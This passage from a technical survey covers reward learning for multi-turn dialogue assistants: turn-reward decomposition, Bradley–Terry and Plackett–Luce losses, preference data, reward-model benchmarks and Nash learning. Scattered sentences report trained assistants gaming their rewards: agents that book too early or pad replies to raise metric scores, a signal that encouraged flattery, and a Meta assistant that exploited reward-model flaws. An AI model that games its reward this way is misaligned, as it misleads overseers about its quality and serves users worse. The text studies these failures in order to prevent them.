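These labels are better understood as targets for the returns than as probabilities of human choice. Under the identity link, the prediction equals the label exactly when the two returns have the same ratio as the two metric scores, here 236 to 186. The loss is therefore lowest when every dialogue's return is proportional to its metric score. Under the exponential link, the returns would have to differ by log(236/186), or 0.24, so they would follow the logarithm of the metric. CASPI has the form of preference learning, but in its main experiments it divides a known score among the turns and uses no human preferences.

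Hard success gives credit only if the system supplies every requested detail, while soft success, used in the example, gives credit for the fraction supplied. Ramachandran and colleagues point out that hard success makes the current turn's reward depend on later turns, which a function of the current turn alone can't represent. Soft success led to a slightly better final score, 108.05 against 106.81.

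Feng and colleagues say that the dialogues in each comparison have the same number of turns. They copied this choice in their own work because dialogues of equal length probably involve tasks of similar difficulty. Using equal lengths also prevents a sum of positive rewards from favouring longer dialogues. However, the network never learns from a comparison in which one assistant finished the job in fewer turns.

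Ramachandran and colleagues show a four-turn conversation in which the third turn, where the booking takes place, gets the highest reward. The second turn, which supplies the information needed for the booking, comes next, and the closing pleasantry gets roughly a tenth as much. The division is sensible, but this is a single example, and there are no true turn rewards to check it against.

### Ranking several dialogues at once

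CASPI compares two dialogues at a time. Feng and colleagues reasoned that a network would learn more from each training step if the step used several dialogues, and they proposed two losses that do this. In both losses, G is a dialogue's undiscounted sum of turn rewards, φ is the link function and N is the number of dialogues.

The first loss, RewardNet, uses the metric scores M:

$$L_{\text{RewardNet}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{M_i}{\sum_k M_k}\,\log\frac{\varphi(G_i)}{\sum_k \varphi(G_k)}$$

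Training moves each dialogue's share of the total strength towards its share of the total metric score. For example, three dialogues with scores of 240, 180 and 120 have target shares of 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. With two dialogues and the identity link, the RewardNet loss is the same as CASPI's.

RewardMLE uses only the order of the dialogues. With the dialogues sorted from best to worst,

$$L_{\text{RewardMLE}} = -\log\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\varphi(G_i)}{\sum_{k=i}^{N}\varphi(G_k)}$$

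The product is the probability of the whole ranking if a judge picks the best dialogue from all N, then the next best from those that remain, and so on. Statisticians call this the Plackett–Luce model, and with two dialogues it becomes the Bradley–Terry model. If three dialogues have returns of 3, 2 and 1 and the link is exponential, the first is picked from all three with probability 0.665 and the second is then picked over the third with probability 0.731, so the whole ranking has probability 0.486.

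RewardMLE is the safer choice if the metric orders dialogues correctly but the margins between its scores mean little. It would treat scores of 240, 180 and 120 exactly like scores of 240, 239 and 20, whereas RewardNet keeps the margins, including any errors in them. RewardMLE also has no target ratio at which to stop, so training keeps pushing the returns apart until it reaches the limit imposed by keeping turn rewards between 0 and 1.

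Feng and colleagues tested both losses on MultiWOZ 2.0. The usual summary metric for this dataset is the combined score, which adds BLEU to the average of Inform and Success. MinTL is the base system, and the other three rows add learned turn rewards to it.

| System | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinTL | 84.88 | 74.91 | 17.89 | 97.78 |
| CASPI, as reproduced | 91.37 | 82.80 | 17.70 | 104.78 |
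| RewardNet, 3 dialogues, identity link | 92.77 | 84.28 | 17.74 | 106.27 |
| RewardMLE, 5 dialogues, exponential link | 91.49 | 83.38 | 18.97 | 106.40 |

Learned turn rewards raised the base system's score by 7 points or more, almost entirely through better task completion. The two new losses, RewardNet and RewardMLE, each scored about a point and a half higher than CASPI. Nearly all of RewardNet's gain came from Inform and Success, while more than three-quarters of RewardMLE's came from BLEU. RewardMLE's replies therefore resembled the clerks' more closely than CASPI's did, but they completed the tasks only slightly more often.

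A difference of a point and a half is small on this benchmark. The rerun CASPI models ranged from 103.4 to 105.8 depending on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. GALAXY, another dialogue system that Feng and colleagues retrained with five seeds, ranged from 100.1 to 109.5. However, versions of RewardNet and RewardMLE that also train the policy directly on the learned rewards beat CASPI on all five seeds, averaging 106.83 and 106.54.

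CASPI's own paper gives a combined score of 108.05, which is higher than any of these averages. Ramachandran and colleagues report the median of five runs, while Feng and colleagues reran the official code and report the mean. Feng and colleagues give this difference as their reason for rerunning CASPI, but it explains little of the gap. In their seed-by-seed results, the median is 105.03, only 0.25 above the mean and about 3 points below the published median. Their best run scored 105.81. Five unlucky seeds are possible, but a difference in settings or software seems at least as likely. The comparison in the table is fairer because the same group ran CASPI and the new losses with the same seeds.

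All these figures are also circular, because the combined score is essentially the metric that supplied the training labels. A high score shows that the turn rewards trained the policy to do well on that metric, but not that users would prefer the resulting assistant.

### Greedy agents, cautious agents and 40 human scores

Ramachandran and colleagues found two problems in their own systems, especially those trained on little data. "Greedy" agents booked too early, for example by booking a taxi before they knew the destination or departure time. "Cautious" agents gave long replies full of unrequested details, which avoids a lower score for leaving something out. Both behaviours score well on Inform and Success. A network that divides a flawed score among turns will produce turn rewards with the same flaws, however well it divides the score.

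The team therefore ran a small trial with human judgement. They trained two CASPI models on 5% of the data, had both write replies for 40 dialogues, and asked a person to score the two versions against each other. They then trained a new reward network on a mix of these comparisons and metric-based ones, and used it to train a fresh model on the same 5%. Three people evaluated the results on 24 dialogues and gave the new model higher marks for appropriateness and fluency. They rated its replies about as appropriate as those of DAMD, an older system trained on all the data.

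This result is encouraging because forty dialogues take little effort to score, but it is weak because one person supplied the training judgements and only three supplied the evaluation. The mixture also combines human labels with labels from the metric, which are on different scales. A person who clearly prefers one dialogue would produce a label near 1, while the metric rarely goes much above 0.6 for a similar difference. The human labels may therefore have influenced the network more than their number suggests. The team expected human scores to eliminate the greedy and cautious behaviour, but did not report whether it became less common.

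### SWEET-RL: giving the critic the answer

These systems used language models that are tiny by current standards, and work since 2025 has turned to assistants that write programs or carry out long tasks. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) still applies the Bradley–Terry loss to a sum over turns. In its main task, an assistant has up to ten rounds to find out what a simulated user wants from a short Python function, then writes the function. Ten hidden tests check whether the code works. In a second task, the assistant designs a web page and is scored on how closely the page resembles a reference page.

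For two attempts at the same task, the label records which one got the higher final score. A language model that serves as the critic then learns a number for each turn by minimising

$$L = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t A^{+}_t-\beta\sum_t A^{-}_t\Big)$$

where + marks the better attempt, − the worse one, and β sets the scale. A is the advantage of a reply, meaning its action value minus the value of the situation in which the assistant gave it. It measures how much better the reply is than what the policy would do on average.

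Advantages can stand in for rewards here because of the way they add up. If each reply completely determines the next situation, the value at the end of one turn cancels against the value at the start of the next, leaving

$$\sum_t A_t = G - V_{\text{start}}$$

Zhou and colleagues omit the starting value in their proof. This doesn't affect the result, because both attempts start from the same task and the value cancels when one sum is subtracted from the other.

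The condition that replies determine what comes next is hard to meet in dialogue. In the hotel example, offering a room straight away led to a return of 8 if the user accepted and −12 if she left. The offer has the same advantage in both cases, because the advantage averages over users, but the label will favour the dialogue in which she accepted. The critic then wrongly attributes the effect of the user's choice to the assistant's replies. These errors average out over enough dialogues, but less predictable users make more dialogues necessary.

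SWEET-RL is distinctive because it gives the critic the reference solution, which the assistant doesn't get. If the finished function has to handle duplicate entries, the critic can rate a question about duplicates highly as soon as the assistant asks it. After training the critic, the team sampled 16 possible replies at each turn, ranked them by advantage, and trained the assistant to favour replies from the top half over those from the bottom half. The main comparison was with multi-turn DPO, which trains the assistant directly on better and worse whole attempts without estimating the merit of each turn.

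| Method, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B | Programs that passed every test |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful attempts | 28.2% |
| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference solution | 31.2% |

In web page design, a model trained with SWEET-RL beat GPT-4o, a much larger model, in 48.2% of comparisons, versus 42.8% for a model trained with multi-turn DPO.

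The bottom row of the table shows that, without the reference solution, inferring turn advantages from whole attempts did worse than not separating the turns at all. In this experiment the benefit came from the extra information in the reference solution, which the turn-by-turn critic used. Many developers have no reference solution to show a critic, especially in open-ended conversation, so they can't expect the same six-point gain. SWEET-RL also did worse than multi-turn DPO when only 3,000 training samples were available.

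A reply's advantage is based on how much more likely its words are under the trained critic than under the original model, averaged over the words. Without the averaging, the assistant learned to write shorter and shorter replies, and its success rate fell to 3.6%.

### Dividing one rating among the turns of a conversation

Social conversation has no hidden tests, and often the only label is a rating at the end. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) introduced GELI, which fits turn rewards so that their sum matches the session's rating and uses signals such as the listener's facial expression to guide how the rating is divided among turns. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) replaces this hand-designed guidance with a language model. Because the data are ratings rather than comparisons, the sum is fitted directly to the rating,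 without the Bradley–Terry model.

The researchers used 1,656 video calls between people, averaging 31 minutes and 159 turns. After each call, the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3-mini the transcript and one listener's rating, and told it to divide the rating among the other speaker's utterances so that the shares added up to the rating. Each share could be positive, negative or zero. In a second version, the transcript also described the listener's expression, gaze and tone of voice. A small network then learned to predict these shares from text alone, so it could reward new replies in conversations that had no rating.

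The summed rewards typically differed from the actual rating by about 5 points, compared with about 13 for the best earlier method and 16 for predicting the average rating for every conversation. The mean squared error was about 25 for the text version and 24 for the version with expressions, against 172 for the best earlier method and 245 for predicting the average.

An accurate total is weak evidence that the right turns got the credit, because splitting any rating equally among 159 turns would also give a perfect sum. As a partial check, the researchers compared the average reward of utterances that drew a positive facial expression with the average for the rest. The difference was −0.001 for the text version, so its rewards were unrelated to the listener's visible reaction. When the transcript included facial expressions, the difference was 0.012, which is in the right direction but small.

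They then used each reward network to train Llama 2, an older language model, and asked 300 crowd workers to choose among the resulting replies. When asked which system they would talk to again, 16.3% chose the original Llama 2, 20.0% the text version, 21.3% the version with expressions and 23.3% the earlier GELI. Just 2.3% chose a system trained on rewards that had to add up to the rating, with no other guidance, although that method matched the total best among the earlier ones. With one label for so many turns, matching the total was clearly not enough, and the guidance accounted for most of the difference in these choices. Because the researchers trained each system only once, the gaps between the guided methods are too small to rank them. They also warn that small changes to the prompt's wording can change the turn rewards considerably.

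Christiano and colleagues had already observed another drawback of ratings. When they fitted rewards to each clip's true total instead of to comparisons, results on the robot tasks were much worse, probably because the totals varied widely in scale. On Atari games, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better.

### Credit from outcomes in 2026

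Much of the work from 2026 uses a final outcome, such as whether an assistant changed a database correctly, instead of comparisons. These methods must still divide the credit for one outcome among many turns. The simplest way is to divide it equally, and *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) provides evidence that this is hard to beat without new information. For assistants that use software tools over several turns, dividing credit equally gave better results than rules that concentrated it on supposedly important turns. The researchers also shuffled the credit among turns as a control, and attributed the worse results to the concentration itself rather than to the choice of the wrong turns.

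One source of new information is an estimate of how well the task is going. *TRACE* (2026) credits each turn with the change in that estimate. Suppose the estimated chance of success is 0.3 before the first turn and 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0 after the first, second and third turns. The turns get credits of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.6, which add up to 0.7, the total progress from start to finish. TRACE uses the logarithm of such estimates, without discounting, and the intermediate values cancel in the same way. The credits therefore stay consistent with the outcome whatever the intermediate estimates are, although a poor estimate will still put credit on the wrong turns. The full method gives up an exact total so that it can also credit a turn for effects that appear a few turns later.

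In a simulated conversation, developers can read the user's emotions directly. *EIBench* (2026) simulates dialogues in which an assistant tries to calm an upset person, and it updates the person's emotional state after every reply. It rewards each turn for the change in that state and adds a reward for the final state. The turn rewards reveal when a reply made things worse in a conversation that ended well, which the final reward can't do. Outside a simulator, developers would have to estimate the user's emotions from their messages.

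*AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) takes the extra information from a second copy of the model that has a description of the required skill. When this copy and the ordinary one assign different probabilities to a reply's words, the method treats the difference as evidence about the turn. It adds up the evidence within each turn, updates a running belief, and uses the change in belief to increase or reduce that turn's share of the outcome. A small assistant, with 7 billion parameters, succeeded in 89.1% of household tasks in a text-based simulation. In Li's tests, the gain depended on combining evidence over whole turns and taking earlier turns into account, not on the local differences alone.

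More detailed credit can also make training less stable. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each turn against a checklist of yes-or-no questions, so they didn't need to infer turn rewards from the outcome. They compared three ways of assigning scores from the same judgements: one per dialogue, one per turn, or one per step within a turn. With finer scores, the assistant improved faster at first, but its training collapsed earlier and more severely. With a single score per dialogue, it kept improving. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the judge's errors, which average out over a whole dialogue but mislead training when each turn has its own score. They kept the detailed checklist and gave each dialogue the average of its turn scores. They expect finer credit to become practical with more reliable judges.

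## Training a reward model directly on human comparisons

A developer who doesn't need to know which turn led to a preference can skip turn rewards and train a reward model directly on human comparisons to score each reply, or each whole conversation, as a single item.

### From a choice to a score

The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Take a conversation that ends with a user message, and sample two replies to it from one or more language models.
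2. Ask a person which reply is better.
3. Run the reward model on the conversation with the first reply, then with the second, to get two scores.
4. Adjust the reward model so that the preferred reply's score rises relative to the other's.

The reward model is itself a language model with a small addition. As Lambert explains, developers attach a layer that converts the model's internal representation of the text, usually taken at the last token of the reply, into a single number. Write x for the conversation, y_c for the chosen reply, y_r for the rejected one and r for the score. The loss for one comparison is

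$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

This is the same cross-entropy loss as before, with a label of 1 for the reply the person chose. Suppose the chosen reply scores 2.1 and the rejected one 1.3. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the person had chosen the other reply, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. As with turn rewards, the size of the gradient on each score is the difference between the label and the prediction. That difference is 0.31 for the expected choice and 0.69 for the surprising one, so the surprising choice changes the model more. According to Lambert, most developers train on the data only once to avoid overfitting.

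Judges often say how much better the chosen reply is, but most developers discard this information. For its language model Llama 2, Meta instead used it to set a margin, which it subtracted from the score difference. If a judge rates the two replies 5 and 2, the margin is 3. If the reward model scores them 2.1 and 1.3, the loss becomes −log σ(0.8 − 3) = 2.31, and training strongly widens the gap until it is well above 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less once there was more data. Another option is to multiply the loss by the strength of the preference, which gives strong preferences more weight without requiring a particular gap. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a scaled loss of this kind because earlier work had found it better than both the plain loss and the margin.

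### One reply or a whole conversation

In most datasets the two items share the same conversation and differ only in the last reply. That makes each item a segment of length one, and the return-based formula for such segments is

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\!\left(\sum_{t=0}^{0}\gamma^t r^A_t-\sum_{t=0}^{0}\gamma^t r^B_t\right)=\sigma(r^A_0-r^B_0)$$

The discount factor drops out because γ⁰ = 1, leaving the direct reward model's formula. The two methods therefore share a likelihood, but the summed-reward method scores every turn and adds up the results, while the direct reward model scores the whole item at once.

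The same formula and training procedure can produce a model that scores replies by immediate reward or by action value, depending on whether raters foresee later turns. In the hotel example, offering a room and asking about parking had the same immediate reward but different action values. If raters consider only the reply in front of them, the model will learn rewards and score the two equally. If they think ahead, it will learn action values and score the parking question 1 higher.

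A reward model trained directly on comparisons of whole conversations can score things that a sum of turn rewards might miss. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2023) analyses preferences of the form σ(s(τ₁) − s(τ₂)), where s scores an entire trajectory τ and need not be a sum over its steps. Suppose an assistant asks for the travel dates twice. Each question is sensible alone, but the conversation shouldn't contain both. A turn reward that depends only on the latest message and the reply can't capture the repetition.

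A turn reward based on the whole conversation so far can capture it by penalising the second question. A developer can split any score for a finished conversation into such rewards by crediting each turn with the change in the score, as *TRACE* does with its estimates of success. So a whole-conversation score is more general than turn rewards only when those rewards leave out some of the history. CASPI's rewards do, because its network's input is a summary of the user's requirements instead of the full conversation.

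Single replies are more practical to compare than whole conversations because the judge reads the history once and only the last reply differs. Two whole conversations can also differ in what the user wanted and how patient the user was, so each label provides less information about the assistant.

### Collecting the comparisons

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT established much of the current practice. Annotators ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled them into the data individually. They instead kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses, so that a prompt with nine replies didn't count six times as much as one with four.

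In the same year, Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons for training a helpful and harmless assistant. Wang and colleagues rate the quality of this early dataset as poor, citing its simple English prompts, replies from a few relatively weak models, and limited quality control of crowd workers.

Their own dataset shows how much more work developers now put into collecting comparisons. It contains 40,476 comparisons of replies from 17 models, covering general questions, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 annotators took part, and those who judged specialist questions needed a relevant degree, programming experience or fluency in the language. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale, ranging from one reply being much better to the other being much better, and each explained their choice in a sentence or two.

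The team kept only the three judgements per pair that agreed best, and discarded pairs where even those three were far apart. Agreement in the remaining data was very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones). Because of the filtering, this figure overstates how often people agree about replies.

The conversations averaged 3.5 turns of context, but annotators judged only the last reply. To avoid text written by ChatGPT, the team replaced the assistant's earlier replies with ones from other models. They left the user's messages unchanged, so a user may seem to respond to something the assistant no longer says. This could make a connected conversation hard to judge, though it matters little when the user's questions are unrelated.

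Role-play, in which the assistant speaks as a fictional character, needs longer conversations and depends more on taste. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, had trained annotators rank five replies in each of about 35,000 multi-turn sessions. They then tried three ways of turning a ranking into pairs:

- neighbours only (first over second, second over third and so on), which gives 4 pairs
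- every pair that includes the best or the worst reply, which gives 7
- all 10 pairs

Training only on pairs of neighbouring replies did not converge reliably, although in principle these pairs are enough, because a consistent scale links them into a full ranking. Ding and colleagues blame the weak training signal from replies of similar quality. Neighbouring replies are also the hardest to tell apart, so their labels are probably the least reliable. The other two methods worked better, and both improved after the team used majority votes to remove uncertain pairs, leaving about 205,000 pairs.

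A company with a popular product can draw on its own users' conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Some annotators read recorded conversations and compared candidates for the final reply. Others chatted with a character and compared two replies at every turn. The team filtered out pairs of replies that differed greatly in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to reward these features for their own sake.

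Meta also tried to use signals that users give without being asked to compare anything, such as a thumbs-up or a decision to keep chatting, but these were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so a model trained on this signal favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the signal encouraged flattery. Nie and colleagues ended up using these signals only to help select training examples, and relied mainly on comparisons by trained annotators.

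### How accurate the scores are

The standard test of a reward model is to give it pairs that people have already judged and count how often the preferred reply gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Few benchmarks test this on multi-turn dialogue. RoleRMBench, which Ding and colleagues built alongside their model, has seven categories, one of which covers coherence over many turns. These are the results from December 2025:

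| Model | Average of seven categories | Multi-turn coherence |
|---|---|---|
| RoleRM | 88.3% | 82.5% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 70.6% | 68.3% |
| Tülu 3 70B reward model | 70.4% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o, as a judge | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5, as a judge | 67.6% | 66.7% |

RoleRM is small, with 8 billion parameters, so its lead comes from the data. But the comparison favours it, because the same team wrote the instructions for the training annotators and the criteria for the benchmark, using the same seven categories. The multi-turn scores are also consistent with a category of only 63 pairs, with RoleRM getting 52 right and the next best, GPT-5-mini, getting 46. Several generations of general models have appeared since, and some may have closed that gap. Even in this category, the two conversations differ only in the final reply, so the benchmark tests whether a model can detect that one reply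 contradicts the history, not whether it can rank two complete dialogues.

The pairs are also clearer than typical ones. An automatic filter passed 713 of 1,000 candidate pairs, and human annotators kept 172 of those. A model that scores 88% on this set would do worse on a random sample of role-play.

For general assistants, Wang and colleagues used two harder tests. RM-Bench inserts errors into good replies from GPT-4o, sometimes by changing a single word. JudgeBench compares correct and incorrect answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. A model trained on the new non-English comparisons scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, where the best earlier reward model had scored 70.1%. On JudgeBench, a model trained on the new English comparisons scored 73.7%, up from a previous best of 64.3%.

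RM-Bench also shows how easily length can mislead these models. When both replies were short, the English model scored the correct one higher in 84.6% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 59.8% when the incorrect reply was longer, and dropped to 54.9% when that reply also had headings and lists. The multilingual model's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 76.7%. A direct reward model doesn't favour long dialogues by summing turn rewards, but it can still learn the same bias from its data.

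Having the model write a critique before it gives a score can improve accuracy. The best such models reached 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, and averaging 32 attempts raised these figures to 85.5% and 78.6%. However, a single critique takes over 100 times as much computation as a plain score, which is a serious obstacle when training needs scores for huge numbers of replies.

A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark doesn't necessarily train a better assistant. Wang and colleagues used three reward models to train the same assistant and tested the results on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult single-turn prompts. The assistant scored 62.4 before this training.

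| Reward model used in training | RM-Bench | Arena Hard score of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| English | 79.9% | 87.0 |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.8 |
| Earlier model (Nemotron) | 70.7% | 80.7 |

The most accurate reward model on RM-Bench produced the weakest of the three assistants on Arena Hard. One possible reason is that a language model judges Arena Hard and may favour long, formatted replies as much as the English reward model does. If so, the same bias lowers a reward model's score on RM-Bench and raises an assistant's score on Arena Hard, and human judges would be needed to tell which benchmark is closer to what users want.

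### Separate and joint scoring in a deployed system

Nie and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model on the same comparisons, both starting from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. One scores each reply separately and is trained with the loss given above. The other, a general preference model, reads both replies together and outputs a number s, where σ(s) is the probability that the first reply is better.

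To compare the models, the team had three annotators judge each pair. The team tested the models against one randomly chosen annotator's label, and separately on only the pairs where all three annotators agreed. The trained models in this table learned from unanimous pairs.

| | Random annotator | All three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, before this training | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Separate scores, trained | 59.0% | 70.9% |
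| Joint reading, before this training | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Joint reading, trained | 60.6% | 72.9% |

Joint reading was about two points more accurate on the unanimous pairs. In the first column, training appears to achieve almost nothing because the team tested against single annotators, whose labels were very noisy. Noise in the training data did much less harm. Models trained on one random label per pair did about as well on the unanimous pairs as models trained only on unanimous labels. A developer with a limited budget should therefore pay for several judgements per pair in the test set and for more pairs in the training set.

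The latest separate-scoring model got 74.6% of the comparisons from recorded conversations right, but only 65.0% of those that annotators made while chatting. Accuracy also depended on recent training data. On comparisons from December 2024, a model trained on data up to November was right 61.9% of the time for recorded conversations and 54.6% for live ones. Adding the December data raised this to 74.2% and 66.9%. Much of what the reward model learns is evidently specific to the current assistant's replies, so a developer has to keep collecting comparisons as the assistant changes.

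Meta uses only the separate scores to train the assistant. It takes a conversation up to some point, has the assistant write several candidates for the next reply, and scores each one without counting anything that comes after it. The joint model helps check the result, because an assistant that has learned to exploit flaws in one reward model will not necessarily fool a different one.

Such checks became important after a failure with the twelfth version of the assistant. According to the reward model, its replies to user traffic beat the previous version's 70.7% of the time, far more than usual. But it won only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations, and when Meta released it to some users, their engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. Training had pushed the assistant towards replies that the reward model overrated. Nie and colleagues now treat a reward-model win rate above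 65% as a warning sign.

The team also found that scores are not comparable between conversations. When they looked for difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average scores, they got four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because longer conversations generally scored lower. This can happen because training only compares replies to the same conversation, so anything that raises or lowers both scores by the same amount cancels out in the loss and is never corrected. The team switched to picking prompts where the scores of different replies varied most.

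### When preferences go in circles

Separate scores and summed turn rewards both place every item on a single scale, so if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C. Changing the link function or the discount factor doesn't remove this constraint, because each dialogue's return is still a single number.

Suppose judges prefer reply A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.7, and the developer collects 100 comparisons of each pair. A wins 70 times against B and 30 times against C, for a total of 100 wins in 200 comparisons. B and C also win 100 each. The best Bradley–Terry fit makes each reply's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Only equal scores do this, by predicting 50 wins in each set of 100 comparisons, so the best fit gives every pair a probability of 0.5. Its average loss is 0.693, whereas a model that predicted the true probability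 of 0.7 for each pair would have a loss of 0.611.

If the three pairs are not equally common, the fit is misleading rather than just uninformative. Suppose the developer collects 200 comparisons of A and B but still 100 of each other pair. The best scores are now about 0.16 for A, 0 for C and −0.16 for B. The model ranks A highest and predicts that it beats C 54% of the time, although people prefer C to A 70% of the time. A ranks highest only because the developer collected more comparisons of it with B, which it usually beats. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out more generally that a reward model's scores depend on which replies it learned from.

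This can happen even if no individual has circular preferences. Suppose a third of users rank three replies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds of users prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A reward model trained on everyone's choices would give all three replies the same score.

### General preference models and Nash learning

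A general preference model can represent such a cycle because it doesn't score items individually. Its output, P(y ≻ y′ | x), is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers reply y to reply y′ in conversation x. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model prompted to choose between two answers, then training it on human choices with the usual cross-entropy loss. They require only that the probabilities for the two orders sum to 1, so if A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats A with probability 0.3.

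The same approach works for whole trajectories. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which of two robot videos showed the task done better. They sampled eight frames from each video so that the model couldn't rely on length. Training on these comparisons also helped the model tell successes from failures when given a single video, so joint training can improve separate scores.

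Without scores, "choose the reply with the highest score" no longer makes sense as a goal for training the assistant. Munos and colleagues replace it with a contest between two policies, π and π′. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a reply from π is preferred to a reply from π′. The goal is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

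This policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that when both sides use it, neither can gain by switching. No opponent can beat it more than half the time. In the cycle with probabilities of 0.7, the policy gives each reply a third of the time. An opponent who always answers A then wins with probability (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5. A policy that always gave A would lose to C 70% of the time.

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy represents a divided population better than a policy trained to maximise a reward model's score. In their example, each of three groups has one strong preference and is otherwise indifferent. The first group always prefers y₂ to y₁, the second y₁ to y₃, and the third y₃ to y₂. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of people, a reward model scores y₁ slightly above the others, and an assistant trained to maximise that score will always give y₁. If the first group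 becomes slightly larger than the others, the assistant will always give y₂ instead. The Nash policy gives y₁ and y₂ 35% of the time each and y₃ 30% of the time, and these shares change smoothly as the group sizes change.

They also show that maximising scores can go wrong even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one policy always gives replies with a score of 1, while another gives a reply with a score of 10 one time in five and otherwise a reply with a score of 0. The second policy has the higher average score, 2 against 1, but people would prefer its reply only 0.2 × σ(9) + 0.8 × σ(−1) = 41.5% of the time. Pacchiano and colleagues define the preference between two policies by their average scores, which here gives σ(2 − 1) = 73% for the second policy. Average scores and the share of comparisons won can therefore disagree about which policy is better, so a developer has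 to decide whether occasional brilliant replies make up for frequent poor ones.

To find the Nash policy, Munos and colleagues have the assistant write one reply and an opponent write another. The reward is the preference model's probability that the assistant's reply is preferred. The opponent is a blend of the current assistant and the version from before training, so the developer doesn't need to store the versions in between. They proved that the method converges in a simplified setting where the policy is a table of probabilities, and tried a neural-network version on text summarisation. In dialogue, the same method would treat one reply, or one whole conversation, as a single move in the game.

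Developers still have good reasons to use scalar scores. Ranking 16 candidate replies takes 16 scores, while comparing them in pairs takes 120 comparisons, or 240 if the developer checks both orders. Scores can also be stored and reused, whereas a pairwise probability applies only to the two replies compared. At Meta, reading both replies together improved accuracy by two points, and some of that gain may come from seeing the replies side by side rather than from capturing cyclic preferences.

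Randomising is also an odd way to handle the divided population of consistent users. Each user has a favourite among A, B and C, and the Nash policy gives it to them a third of the time. A reward model that also took the user's group as an input could use ordinary scores to rank each user's favourite highest, so everyone could get their favourite every time. The cycle came from pooling people who want different things, so a developer who can tell the groups apart doesn't need a general preference model to deal with it.

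It is hard to tell from existing data how common cycles are in judgements of dialogue, because of how developers collect the data. In HelpSteer3-Preference, each conversation has only two replies, and a cycle needs three. The annotators for RoleRM ranked five replies in order, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle. To find out, a developer would have to take sets of three replies to the same conversation and have the same people judge all three pairs separately. Judges who chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of the sets, so cycles would be evidence against a single scale only if they were more common than people's ordinary inconsistency predicts.

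## Checking whether people judge by summed reward

A return-based preference model is also a theory of how people judge. It assumes that only the rewards inside a segment affect the choice, not what came before or what is likely to follow. It assumes that these rewards add up, so an extra 0.5 on one turn helps a dialogue by the same amount whatever happened on the other turns. The order of the turns matters only through the discount factor, which can reduce the weight of later turns but can't give extra weight to the best or worst turn. Finally, it assumes that judges make fewer errors as the gap between the two totals grows.

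The assumption about errors is the least controversial. In the three-day retest of chatbot comparisons, people were more consistent when they had seen a large difference. A direct reward model makes the same assumption but doesn't fix how turns are weighted. It can learn to ignore greetings, or to give a ten-turn conversation a low score because of one rude reply. If people don't add up turns, a direct reward model can adapt, but fitted turn rewards will be distorted.

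### Regret

Knox and colleagues give an example in which the sum seems to favour the wrong segment. In one segment, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car is about to crash, but its driver escapes with a scrape. The first segment has the higher partial return because only the second car has incurred a penalty. Most people would presumably prefer the second segment, because they notice how good each car's situation is at the start and at the end.

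Regret takes both into account. For a segment with partial return G,

$$\text{regret} = V^*_{\text{start}} - (G + V^*_{\text{end}})$$

V* is the value under the best possible policy. Regret is therefore the best return available at the start of the segment, minus the best return still possible given what happened in it. When outcomes don't depend on chance, a segment of perfect choices has a regret of 0 and every mistake adds to it. The regret preference model applies the logistic function to the difference in regret, so the segment with less regret is more likely to be preferred.

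Suppose an assistant in segment 1 deals with a demanding user without making mistakes. In segment 2, another assistant starts with an easy user and has a few pleasant turns, but leaves the user impatient.

| | Start value | Partial return | End value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 − (1 + 2) = 0 |
| Segment 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 − (2 + 1) = 2 |

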